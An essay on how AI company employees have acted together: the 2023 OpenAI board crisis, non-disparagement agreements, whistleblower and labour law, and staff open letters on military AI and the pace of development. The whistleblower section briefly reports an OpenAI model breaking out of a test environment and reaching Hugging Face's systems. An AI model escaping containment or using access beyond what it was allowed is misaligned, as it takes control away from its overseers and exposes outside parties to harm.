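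The directors made Murati interim chief executive, having told her only the night before. Brockman lost his board seat and resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers followed him: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Szymon Sidor; and Aleksander Madry, who led a team that assessed the risks of AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. GeekWire found this email among the exhibits that Musk's lawyers had selected to support his lawsuit.

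Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Meanwhile, the remaining directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would run both companies. Sutskever opposed the merger, and he recalled in his deposition that the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles.

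On Sunday Altman and Brockman returned to the office to negotiate. Murati and other executives urged the board to reinstate them, and several executives wanted the directors to resign, according to press reports that Fortune (2023) collected. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

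The staff letter began to circulate on Monday 20 November. Its signatories threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever signed it four days after voting to dismiss Altman.

On Tuesday Altman discussed possible new directors with Nadella and Scott by text message, and they rejected some of the names. Late that night OpenAI announced that he would return under a new board of D'Angelo, former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and economist Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

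### Why nearly everyone signed

The employees made one demand, which was about who should run OpenAI. They could sign without having an opinion on how fast OpenAI should develop AI or what a nonprofit owed to humanity. Employees who wanted more safety testing could sign alongside those who wanted less. A campaign to slow down would have to decide which model to delay and for how long, and it would lose some supporters with each decision.

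The letter also had prominent backers from the start. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's name came first. Employees who protest at work usually worry that their managers will punish them, but here the managers were signing too, so the main risk came from a board that had already lost control of the company.

Employees could watch the number of signatures grow. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* gives an early count of more than 500. The published copy of the letter carried 599 signatures, and about 700 people had signed by the time Silicon Republic reported on it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) puts the total at 747 at the end of Monday. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to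 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), but nobody has disputed that a large majority of employees signed.

The Guardian reported that once the letter was public, employees posted the same sentence on social media: "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The posts and the public count of signatures made the staff's willingness to act common knowledge. By Monday afternoon, the count had reached the threshold, in Granovetter's sense, of even an employee who would act only after 500 others had.

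Microsoft's job offer made it easier for OpenAI's employees to leave. An employee who resigns alone loses her colleagues, her projects and her unvested equity, but Microsoft was willing to take everyone at once. According to Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told Nadella and Altman that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. The smaller sum averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, though the earliest would have received far more than the rest.

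The timing weakens this part of the explanation a little. Scott did not publicly promise to match everyone's pay until Tuesday, when nearly all the employees had already signed. Before that, they had an offer of jobs and a verbal assurance about pay that some of them doubted, according to Best of AI's summary of Business Insider's reporting. But signing did not oblige anyone to resign, so employees could sign first and find out about the pay later.

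Many of the signatories apparently did not want to leave. A former employee told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, as Wccftech also reports. The bluff worked because the directors could not safely test it. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage, according to Luciano-Adams's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026). Sutskever told the jury he had changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed, according to Hemmadi's *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (2026).

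Employees also had a reason to hurry, because a staff share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion was due to close at the beginning of December. The buyers, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. In most campaigns at work, employees protect their income by keeping quiet, but at OpenAI they all seemed likely to lose a payout if everyone did so.

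Employees could still have been free riders, since the sale would go ahead for everyone if Altman returned. But signing carried almost no risk once hundreds of others had signed, and if Altman returned, his staff would know who had not signed.

### Money, loyalty, pressure or silence

The simplest explanation is that employees were protecting their wealth. Buyers in a planned share sale intended to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other investors. If employees had sold the full $1 billion in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. Business Insider put the usual equity package at $2 million over four years, on top of salaries that typically started at $300,000. The sale was in doubt within days of Altman's dismissal (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). It was back on track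 as soon as he returned (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*).

This shows that employees had a strong financial motive, but not how many of them acted on it. Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman fits the theory poorly. By Lightcap's figures, his vested stake was worth about $4 billion, probably more than any colleague's. He said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing it. Any witness might prefer to say that, but his vote did put the money at risk.

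A second possibility is that employees trusted Altman and wanted him back. The first resignations support this, because Brockman and the three researchers left on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Madry left even though his work was to look for dangers in AI. Other signatures are weaker evidence of trust. Murati and Sutskever both signed, although they had supplied the evidence against Altman. Murati testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman rejected such descriptions in court and called himself honest and trustworthy, as Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

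Social pressure probably explains some of the later signatures. Business Insider reported that many employees felt pushed to sign. That evidence is second-hand and partly anonymous, but it is plausible because by Monday night only 23 people had not signed, and a manager could have worked out who they were. In Kuran's model, people in this position publicly support the larger camp whatever they think in private. This pressure explains the last hundred signatures much better than the first hundred, when not signing would have attracted no attention.

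The board's silence helped with all of this. The signatories complained about how the board had removed Altman and wrote that its conduct showed it was not competent to oversee OpenAI. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, according to Courthouse News. Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

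The directors kept their plan secret before the vote because they thought Altman would stop them if he found out. After the vote they no longer had that reason, and they could have described the safety reviews or asked Murati to tell staff what she had told the directors. Persuading even a few dozen employees would have left other doubters less isolated. But the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given staff reasons to sign, and a fuller explanation might only have reduced the signatures from 747 to 600.

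No one can separate these motives cleanly, because almost everyone signed. Testing the financial explanation would require comparing employees with a lot of equity to those with little, and 23 holdouts are too few for that. The order of events is more helpful. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board were visible on Friday night. Microsoft's offer then made it safer to threaten to leave, and the public count drew in people who might not have signed alone. Throughout, the share sale gave almost everyone a reason to want the same result, so it probably mattered a great deal even to employees who sincerely admired Altman.

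### Was it a vote against caution?

The law firm WilmerHale later investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because it was concerned about product safety, security or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it, and that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

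The new board had reasons to welcome this finding, and it released only the summary. In 2026, former directors testified that they had raised concerns about safety processes, according to Courthouse News. Sutskever's document also accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). The two accounts are compatible, because a director who cannot rely on what the chief executive says about safety reviews has a safety problem even if she doesn't want to delay any particular model.

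Nobody had proposed a slowdown to the staff, so they did not reject one, but they did reject the idea that OpenAI's purpose might matter more than its survival. When executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. That is a coherent position for a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, and Toner, as an independent director, had no equity to sway her against it. The signatories quoted her reply in their letter as a reason for the directors to resign.

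### Do AI staff want to go slower than their managers?

Some supporters of slower development hope that employees with more power would slow their companies down. Contributors to *Unions for AI safety?*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, disagreed about this. One had talked to people at AI companies and suspected that many researchers want to move at least as fast as their leaders, because they own equity, enjoy working on the newest technology or want to change the world. This contributor also remembered reports of people leaving Google for companies such as OpenAI because they found Google too cautious.

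People also move in the other direction, as when seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic. But another contributor pointed out that each cautious person who leaves makes the remaining staff less cautious on average. Employers may also stop hiring people who express concern about safety if they come to associate that concern with slowing the company down.

AI researchers were divided over the pace of AI progress a month before Altman's dismissal. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred a slower rate than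 the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one.

About 70% of respondents to the same survey wanted society to prioritize safety research more. Many researchers evidently want more work on safety but don't want AI to arrive later, so a petition for safety research would attract people who would not sign one for a delay. The sample also included many academics, who have no stake in an AI company, and the answers are now three years old.

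Opinion inside the companies may have shifted since then. More than 1,200 employees signed the July 2026 petition for an international way to slow development, although many of them presumably owned equity. But employees could sign it without accepting that their own employer should fall behind, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they would support a delay at one company.

Equity gives staff at AI companies a financial interest in raising the company's valuation that most workers lack, though Sutskever's vote shows that it doesn't determine what a person will do. If the valuation doubles, a researcher with $2 million of equity gains another $2 million, while a cleaner or content moderator who works for a contractor gains little. Any harm from a rushed model falls mostly on other people. The researcher may still be more cautious than her chief executive, because he has the same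 conflict on a larger scale. An anonymous survey of employees' equity and their views on the pace of development would show how strongly the two are linked.

One defender of unions in the forum discussion argued against this comparison, suggesting that a company whose managers must bargain with employees will move more carefully than one whose managers decide alone, even if the employees are no more cautious than the managers. Workers have often stopped work over safety, but mostly when they were in danger themselves. At OpenAI, the staff used their power to overrule the three independent directors, who had no equity in the company.

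## What do contracts and the law let AI staff do together?

Most of OpenAI's senior managers sided with the employees who threatened to resign in November 2023. Staff who fell out with their managers were in a much weaker position, because OpenAI required them to stay silent to keep their shares when they left. The news site Vox revealed this requirement in May 2024.

### Shares in exchange for silence

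Employees who left OpenAI could lose even their vested units, the stakes that OpenAI issued in place of ordinary shares. Leavers had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep these units, according to the company's separation letter, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox's report. The exit agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging the ban, according to a Vox passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo reports that some leavers had only a week to decide.

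Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. Few people will risk that much to criticise a former employer, especially when everyone else shares the benefit. The secrecy rule made it even harder to resist, because people who had signed could not say so, and someone willing to refuse alongside ten others had no easy way to find them.

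Altman apologised, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But both men's signatures reportedly appeared on documents that Vox obtained. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI promised former employees on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

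The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with $2 million at stake who sees a 5% chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $100,000.

Some of the agreements may have been unlawful anyway. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, ruled that a hospital could not offer laid-off workers severance agreements with broad promises of silence. The ruling does not apply to supervisors.

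### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while nobody yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

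- to drop agreements that ban criticism about risks, and never to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with the public too, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

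The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also criticized them for saying little about what safe development would look like. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer conceded that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges had so little detail.

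OpenAI has moved furthest on the first two requests. It set up an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI published a revised policy in January 2026.

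Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It has since published one covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. AIWI considers OpenAI's policy more comprehensive, and notes that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish theirs. According to The Information, one unnamed company answered AIWI's campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

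### Reporting a danger

A company can rewrite its own policy, so campaigners have also sought legal protection. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers companies that train AI models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It gives different rights to different employees, but anyone on staff may report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. Covered companies with revenue above $500 million must publish rules for managing catastrophic risks, so if one ignores its rules, any employee can tell the state's attorney general.

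Only "covered employees" may report a danger that breaks no law. They are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a fatal loss of control over a model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that courts could read this definition to include everyone in information security or only a few members of a safety team. Contractors get no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of covered employees.

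The danger must also be a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however large.

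Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate, according to the text on FindLaw. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to directors every quarter. No company may enforce a contract that blocks these reports. But the law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency, so it falls well short of the fourth request in the 2024 letter.

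If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state can fine the company only $10,000 per violation, though she can also sue for damages.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Congress has considered, would give broader protection to current and former employees and contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, including to members of Congress. An employee who won her case would get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive her rights.

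Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether present law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. The bill would protect her if she reasonably believed that OpenAI was failing to deal with a specific danger. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). No federal statute overrode state AI laws at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), so California's rules still applied.

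The European Union protects more kinds of people. Its 2019 whistleblowing directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, and in some urgent cases lets them go public, according to Koivula and Koch. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. On the same day the EU's AI Office gained formal powers to investigate and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). People with a professional connection to a developer can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to send the office reports and answer its questions anonymously. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, they should hear what the office has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

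### Opposing a lawful decision

Whistleblower laws protect people who pass on information. An engineer who learns that her company skipped a test required by its published safety rules has a violation to report. But if the company runs every test and releases the model three months earlier than she and 200 colleagues think wise, they have no violation to report or secret to reveal. A general worry about pace would probably not count as a "specific" danger even under the Senate bill. She and her colleagues want to put pressure on their employer, which in the United States is a matter for labour law.

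The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 shields protected concerted activity, meaning joint action by employees over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop, even though they had made no formal demand.

The act does not protect supervisors, meaning people who can use their own judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or direct others. Nor does it protect managers who set company policy. Job titles do not determine who is covered, so a "team lead" who only coordinates a project may still count as an employee. But the senior researchers who could most easily stop a project are also the most likely to lack this protection.

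A union that wins the support of most employees in a workplace can make the company bargain, but only over wages, hours and working conditions. *First National Maintenance* (1981) shows how little this may help employees who object to a business decision. A cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home in a dispute over its fee and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects of the decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. The Court also gave product design and financing as examples of choices that affect employment only indirectly, and decisions about release dates look similar.

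*Organized Labor Is Key to Governing Big Tech* (Paslaski, 2024) lists this case among those in which courts made employers bargain, but the main ruling was the opposite. Paslaski is right that a company can agree to discuss other subjects, but a union breaks the law if it refuses to sign a contract until the company gives way on one of them. The Alphabet Workers Union avoids these rules by not seeking official certification, but Paslaski notes that this leaves it with no legal right to make Alphabet bargain.

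Employees can strike, but in *Mackay* (1938) the Supreme Court said that an employer may hire permanent replacements for them. Replaced strikers go on a list for future vacancies. Only people who strike over an employer's breach of labour law can demand their jobs back at once. An employee who refuses to work on a rushed model but continues her other tasks risks more, because the law generally does not protect partial strikes and her employer can dismiss her.

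### Would a protest about pace qualify?

On a pessimistic reading of the law, the speed of development is a product decision, so staff who protest against it are acting as concerned citizens and not as employees. In a 1953 case that supports this reading, the Supreme Court let a North Carolina television station dismiss technicians for disloyalty. The technicians were in a dispute over their contract, but they had handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes and did not mention the dispute. AI researchers who publicly called their employer's new model reckless, without connecting it to their own work, could be dismissed for the same reason.

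The labour lawyer Matt Bruenig largely disagreed with a pessimistic assessment of this kind in 2026, and his reply persuaded its author that a union at an AI company was more feasible than they had thought. The law gives some support to the optimistic view, because the right to act together is wider than the right to make an employer bargain. Staff may therefore be free to protest about a decision that the company can refuse to negotiate.

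In *Eastex* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who handed out a newsletter about a state labour law and the federal minimum wage, neither of which their employer controlled. It added that some causes would be too weakly connected to the workers' interests as employees to be protected.

Legal protection therefore depends largely on what the staff ask for. If 300 engineers complain that a release date forces them to work 80 hours a week and leaves no time for testing, the law probably protects them because they are protesting about hours, even if they care more about the tests. They could also ask for the right to refuse work that they consider dangerous to the public. At Anthropic, where AI already writes most of the code, they could argue that faster development threatens their own jobs. Demanding that a model be delayed only for the sake of humanity is much riskier. The optimistic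 reading is more convincing about whether staff can organise than about whether they can force a company to negotiate over its release schedule.

Employees who petition a government are better protected in California. State law forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and the state's highest court ruled in 1979 that supporting a cause counts as political activity.

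### Staff on visas

Foreign employees have more to lose. Someone on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Joining a strike does not by itself breach the terms of the visa, but a striker whom the company replaces may not have a job to go back to. She can usually change employers without entering the annual visa lottery again if the new employer files the paperwork in time. If she is waiting for a green card through her current employer, she may have to repeat part of that process. In Granovetter's terms, her threshold for joining will be higher than that of a citizen with the same opinions and shares.

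### Staff in Britain

Google DeepMind's London staff, some of whom have campaigned for a union, come under British law, which lets a union seek recognition from any employer with at least 21 workers. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order recognition if enough workers support it. The employer then has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so British workers cannot force it to discuss the pace of research either.

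British strikers have better protection from dismissal, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed a twelve-week limit on it. But the strike must follow a ballot and mainly concern matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 a union at the BBC threatened to stop the satellite broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. One of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract that excused its members from such broadcasts. DeepMind researchers who wanted to strike over a dangerous project could likewise first ask for a right not to work on it.

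British whistleblowers also face a lower bar than Californians. They can report a likely danger to the health or safety of even one person.

### Staff at rival companies

Employees who fear that a rival will overtake their company may want to act with that rival's staff. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but it largely exempts workers. The Clayton Act of 1914 states that human labour is not a commodity, and in 1941 the Supreme Court held that a union may pursue its own interests as long as it does not combine with non-labour groups. Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore join one union and strike at both companies over their working conditions. A joint strike purely to limit the supply of AI models would be harder to defend.

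Joint petitions to a government are safer. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that even competing companies may lobby together for laws that reduce competition, so the staff who petitioned in July 2026 for an international slowdown ran little antitrust risk.

Contractors have less freedom to act together. In 1990 the Court ruled against private lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, because it regarded them as separate businesses. Freelance model testers who jointly refused work until their rates rose could face the same objection. Labour law also bars a union from striking at one company to make it cut ties with another. A union at Amazon, for instance, could not call a strike to make Amazon stop renting computers to Anthropic.

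The antitrust exemption for workers does not cover their employers. If staff persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic to promise each other a six-month delay, the two companies could face an antitrust case, and a union that helped arrange the deal could lose its protection. A good motive might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition, after a society of engineers argued that without its ban on competitive bidding, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The companies would have a better defence if they agreed on a testing standard and each chose its own release date. Congress could also order the delay itself or exempt such agreements from antitrust law.

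## What have open letters by AI staff achieved?

Employees who object to a lawful decision can at least say so together in an open letter. They don't need a union, a strike ballot or a leaked document, and signing takes a minute.

Three campaigns by AI staff have each drawn hundreds or thousands of signatures. In 2018 Google employees protested against their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. In February 2026 staff at Google and OpenAI signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, which also concerned military uses of AI. Only *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was about the speed of development, and it called for the means to slow down later but did not ask any company to slow down now.

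| | Project Maven letter (2018) | *We Will Not Be Divided* (February 2026) | *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Google should cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Google and OpenAI should refuse to allow mass domestic surveillance and autonomous killing | The US government should support work on tools for slowing AI |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | Almost 1,000 | More than 1,300 |
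| Verification | Staff signed inside Google | Organisers checked that signers worked at the two companies | The public list gives an employer for each signer |
| Anonymity | No public list of names | About half anonymous | About a quarter anonymous |
| Company response | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI weapons | OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |
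| Lasting effect | The pledge lasted until 2025 | Neither company joined Anthropic's refusal | Executives and lawmakers adopted the language, but the request is unmet |

### The contract Google gave up

Google employees learned early in 2018 that the company was supplying AI software to Project Maven. About 4,000 of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

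In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Pichai then published a set of AI principles, in which the company pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the new principles.

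No other open letter by AI staff has won as much as the Maven letter. Google could grant the main request without waiting for a rival or a government, and doing so was cheap. The Maven contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, while Alphabet's revenue the year before was about $110 billion. Losing a hundred unhappy engineers could easily have cost Google more than the contract brought in.

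Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Engineers who did not want to help with it themselves got what they wanted, but those who wanted nobody to do it got very little.

Google's ban on AI for weapons and surveillance was only a company policy, so the executives who had written it could delete it, and staff had no contract or law with which to enforce it. Google reversed the ban in February 2025, after six years and eight months, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. In 2026 Google agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work.

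### Showing rivals' staff where the others stood

In February 2026 Anthropic was negotiating a revised contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". Pentagon officials wanted OpenAI and Google to accept the same standard, and Elon Musk's company xAI had already done so, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. If Google's executives expected OpenAI to accept, they could conclude that refusing would lose Google the work without preventing either use.

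Employees of Google and OpenAI began to sign *We Will Not Be Divided* on Thursday 26 February. They urged the leaders of both companies to put aside their differences and refuse together. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." They said the letter would create "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). In Chwe's terms, they wanted to create common knowledge among employees of rival companies who shared no meetings or message channels.

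A list of signatures can create common knowledge only if readers trust it. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified each signature but let signers hide their names from the public. A hesitant employee could still see from an anonymous signature that one more colleague had signed, but not whether that colleague was on her team.

By 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the count soon passed 450, with about half of the signers named. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put it at almost a thousand. Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so less than half a percent of the two workforces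 signed, though many Alphabet employees don't work on AI.

Employees learned from the letter what other employees thought. Google's executives were worried instead about what Altman would do. He wrote to his staff that same Thursday evening that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic, and that he still hoped for a deal covering classified work. OpenAI had a deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Nolan reports that it seemed to have agreed to the terms Anthropic had rejected.

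Altman argued that OpenAI could protect its red lines in other ways, by confining its models to the cloud, which would keep them out of the weapons themselves, and by having researchers with security clearances track how the military used them. Amodei called this "safety theater". After several days of criticism, Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added wording against surveillance of Americans. Customers and commentators had complained as loudly as staff, so it is hard to credit the letter with the change.

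Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics since late 2024, quit in protest at the deal, according to Nolan. She wrote that the limits on domestic surveillance without a judge's oversight and on weapons that kill without human approval "deserved more deliberation than they got". She gave up far more by resigning than she would have by signing a letter, but OpenAI could replace one executive. In 2023 Microsoft offered jobs to everyone who left OpenAI, but nobody made its staff a similar offer in 2026.

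In March, Anthropic filed two lawsuits against its designation as a supply chain risk. Hours later, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders to a case give the court their views. The employees argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI.

Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among them. More than 100 of Google's AI employees had earlier written to him to demand the same limits on Gemini that Anthropic wanted on Claude, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*.

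The brief had an advantage over the open letter because its signatories worked for companies that stood to win the contracts Anthropic lost, which gave a judge less reason to suspect them of self-interest. They could also sign without criticising their own employers. The brief's influence is impossible to measure because Anthropic's own lawyers were also making the case.

### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

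*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. It said that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Its only request was for the U.S. government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

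They didn't specify the tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these, 62 came from Meta staff. That evening Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, took the three companies with the most signatures and compared each one's count with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his figures.

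| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough, partly because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date. The Google share is probably too high because it is based on only 10,219 employees, a small part of the company, while the signatories include people from other parts, such as its cloud business. The number of signatories kept growing, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put it at 1,324 by 2 August. If the later signatures came from the same companies in the same proportions, the overall share rose to about 5%.

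At OpenAI in 2023, 97% of staff signed the letter calling for Altman's return. The low share in 2026 is surprising at Anthropic, because its chief executive had signed the letter and the company had publicly endorsed it, so employees did not have to fear management's reaction. Some employees may have disagreed with the letter or not heard about it in time. Others may have left it to their colleagues, since one more name on a list of a thousand adds little. OpenAI's staff also had a payout at stake in 2023.

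### Why senior people could sign

*Pacing the Frontier* was written so that people who disagreed about a slowdown could all sign it. Mowshowitz picks out three choices that helped. The letter asked for preparation and left the decision to slow down for later, it used the word "pace" where earlier campaigns had used "pause" or "shutdown", and it did not spell out how bad the worst outcome might be.

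The signatories held a wide range of views on slowing AI development. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as @viemccoy signed but opposed any stop. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

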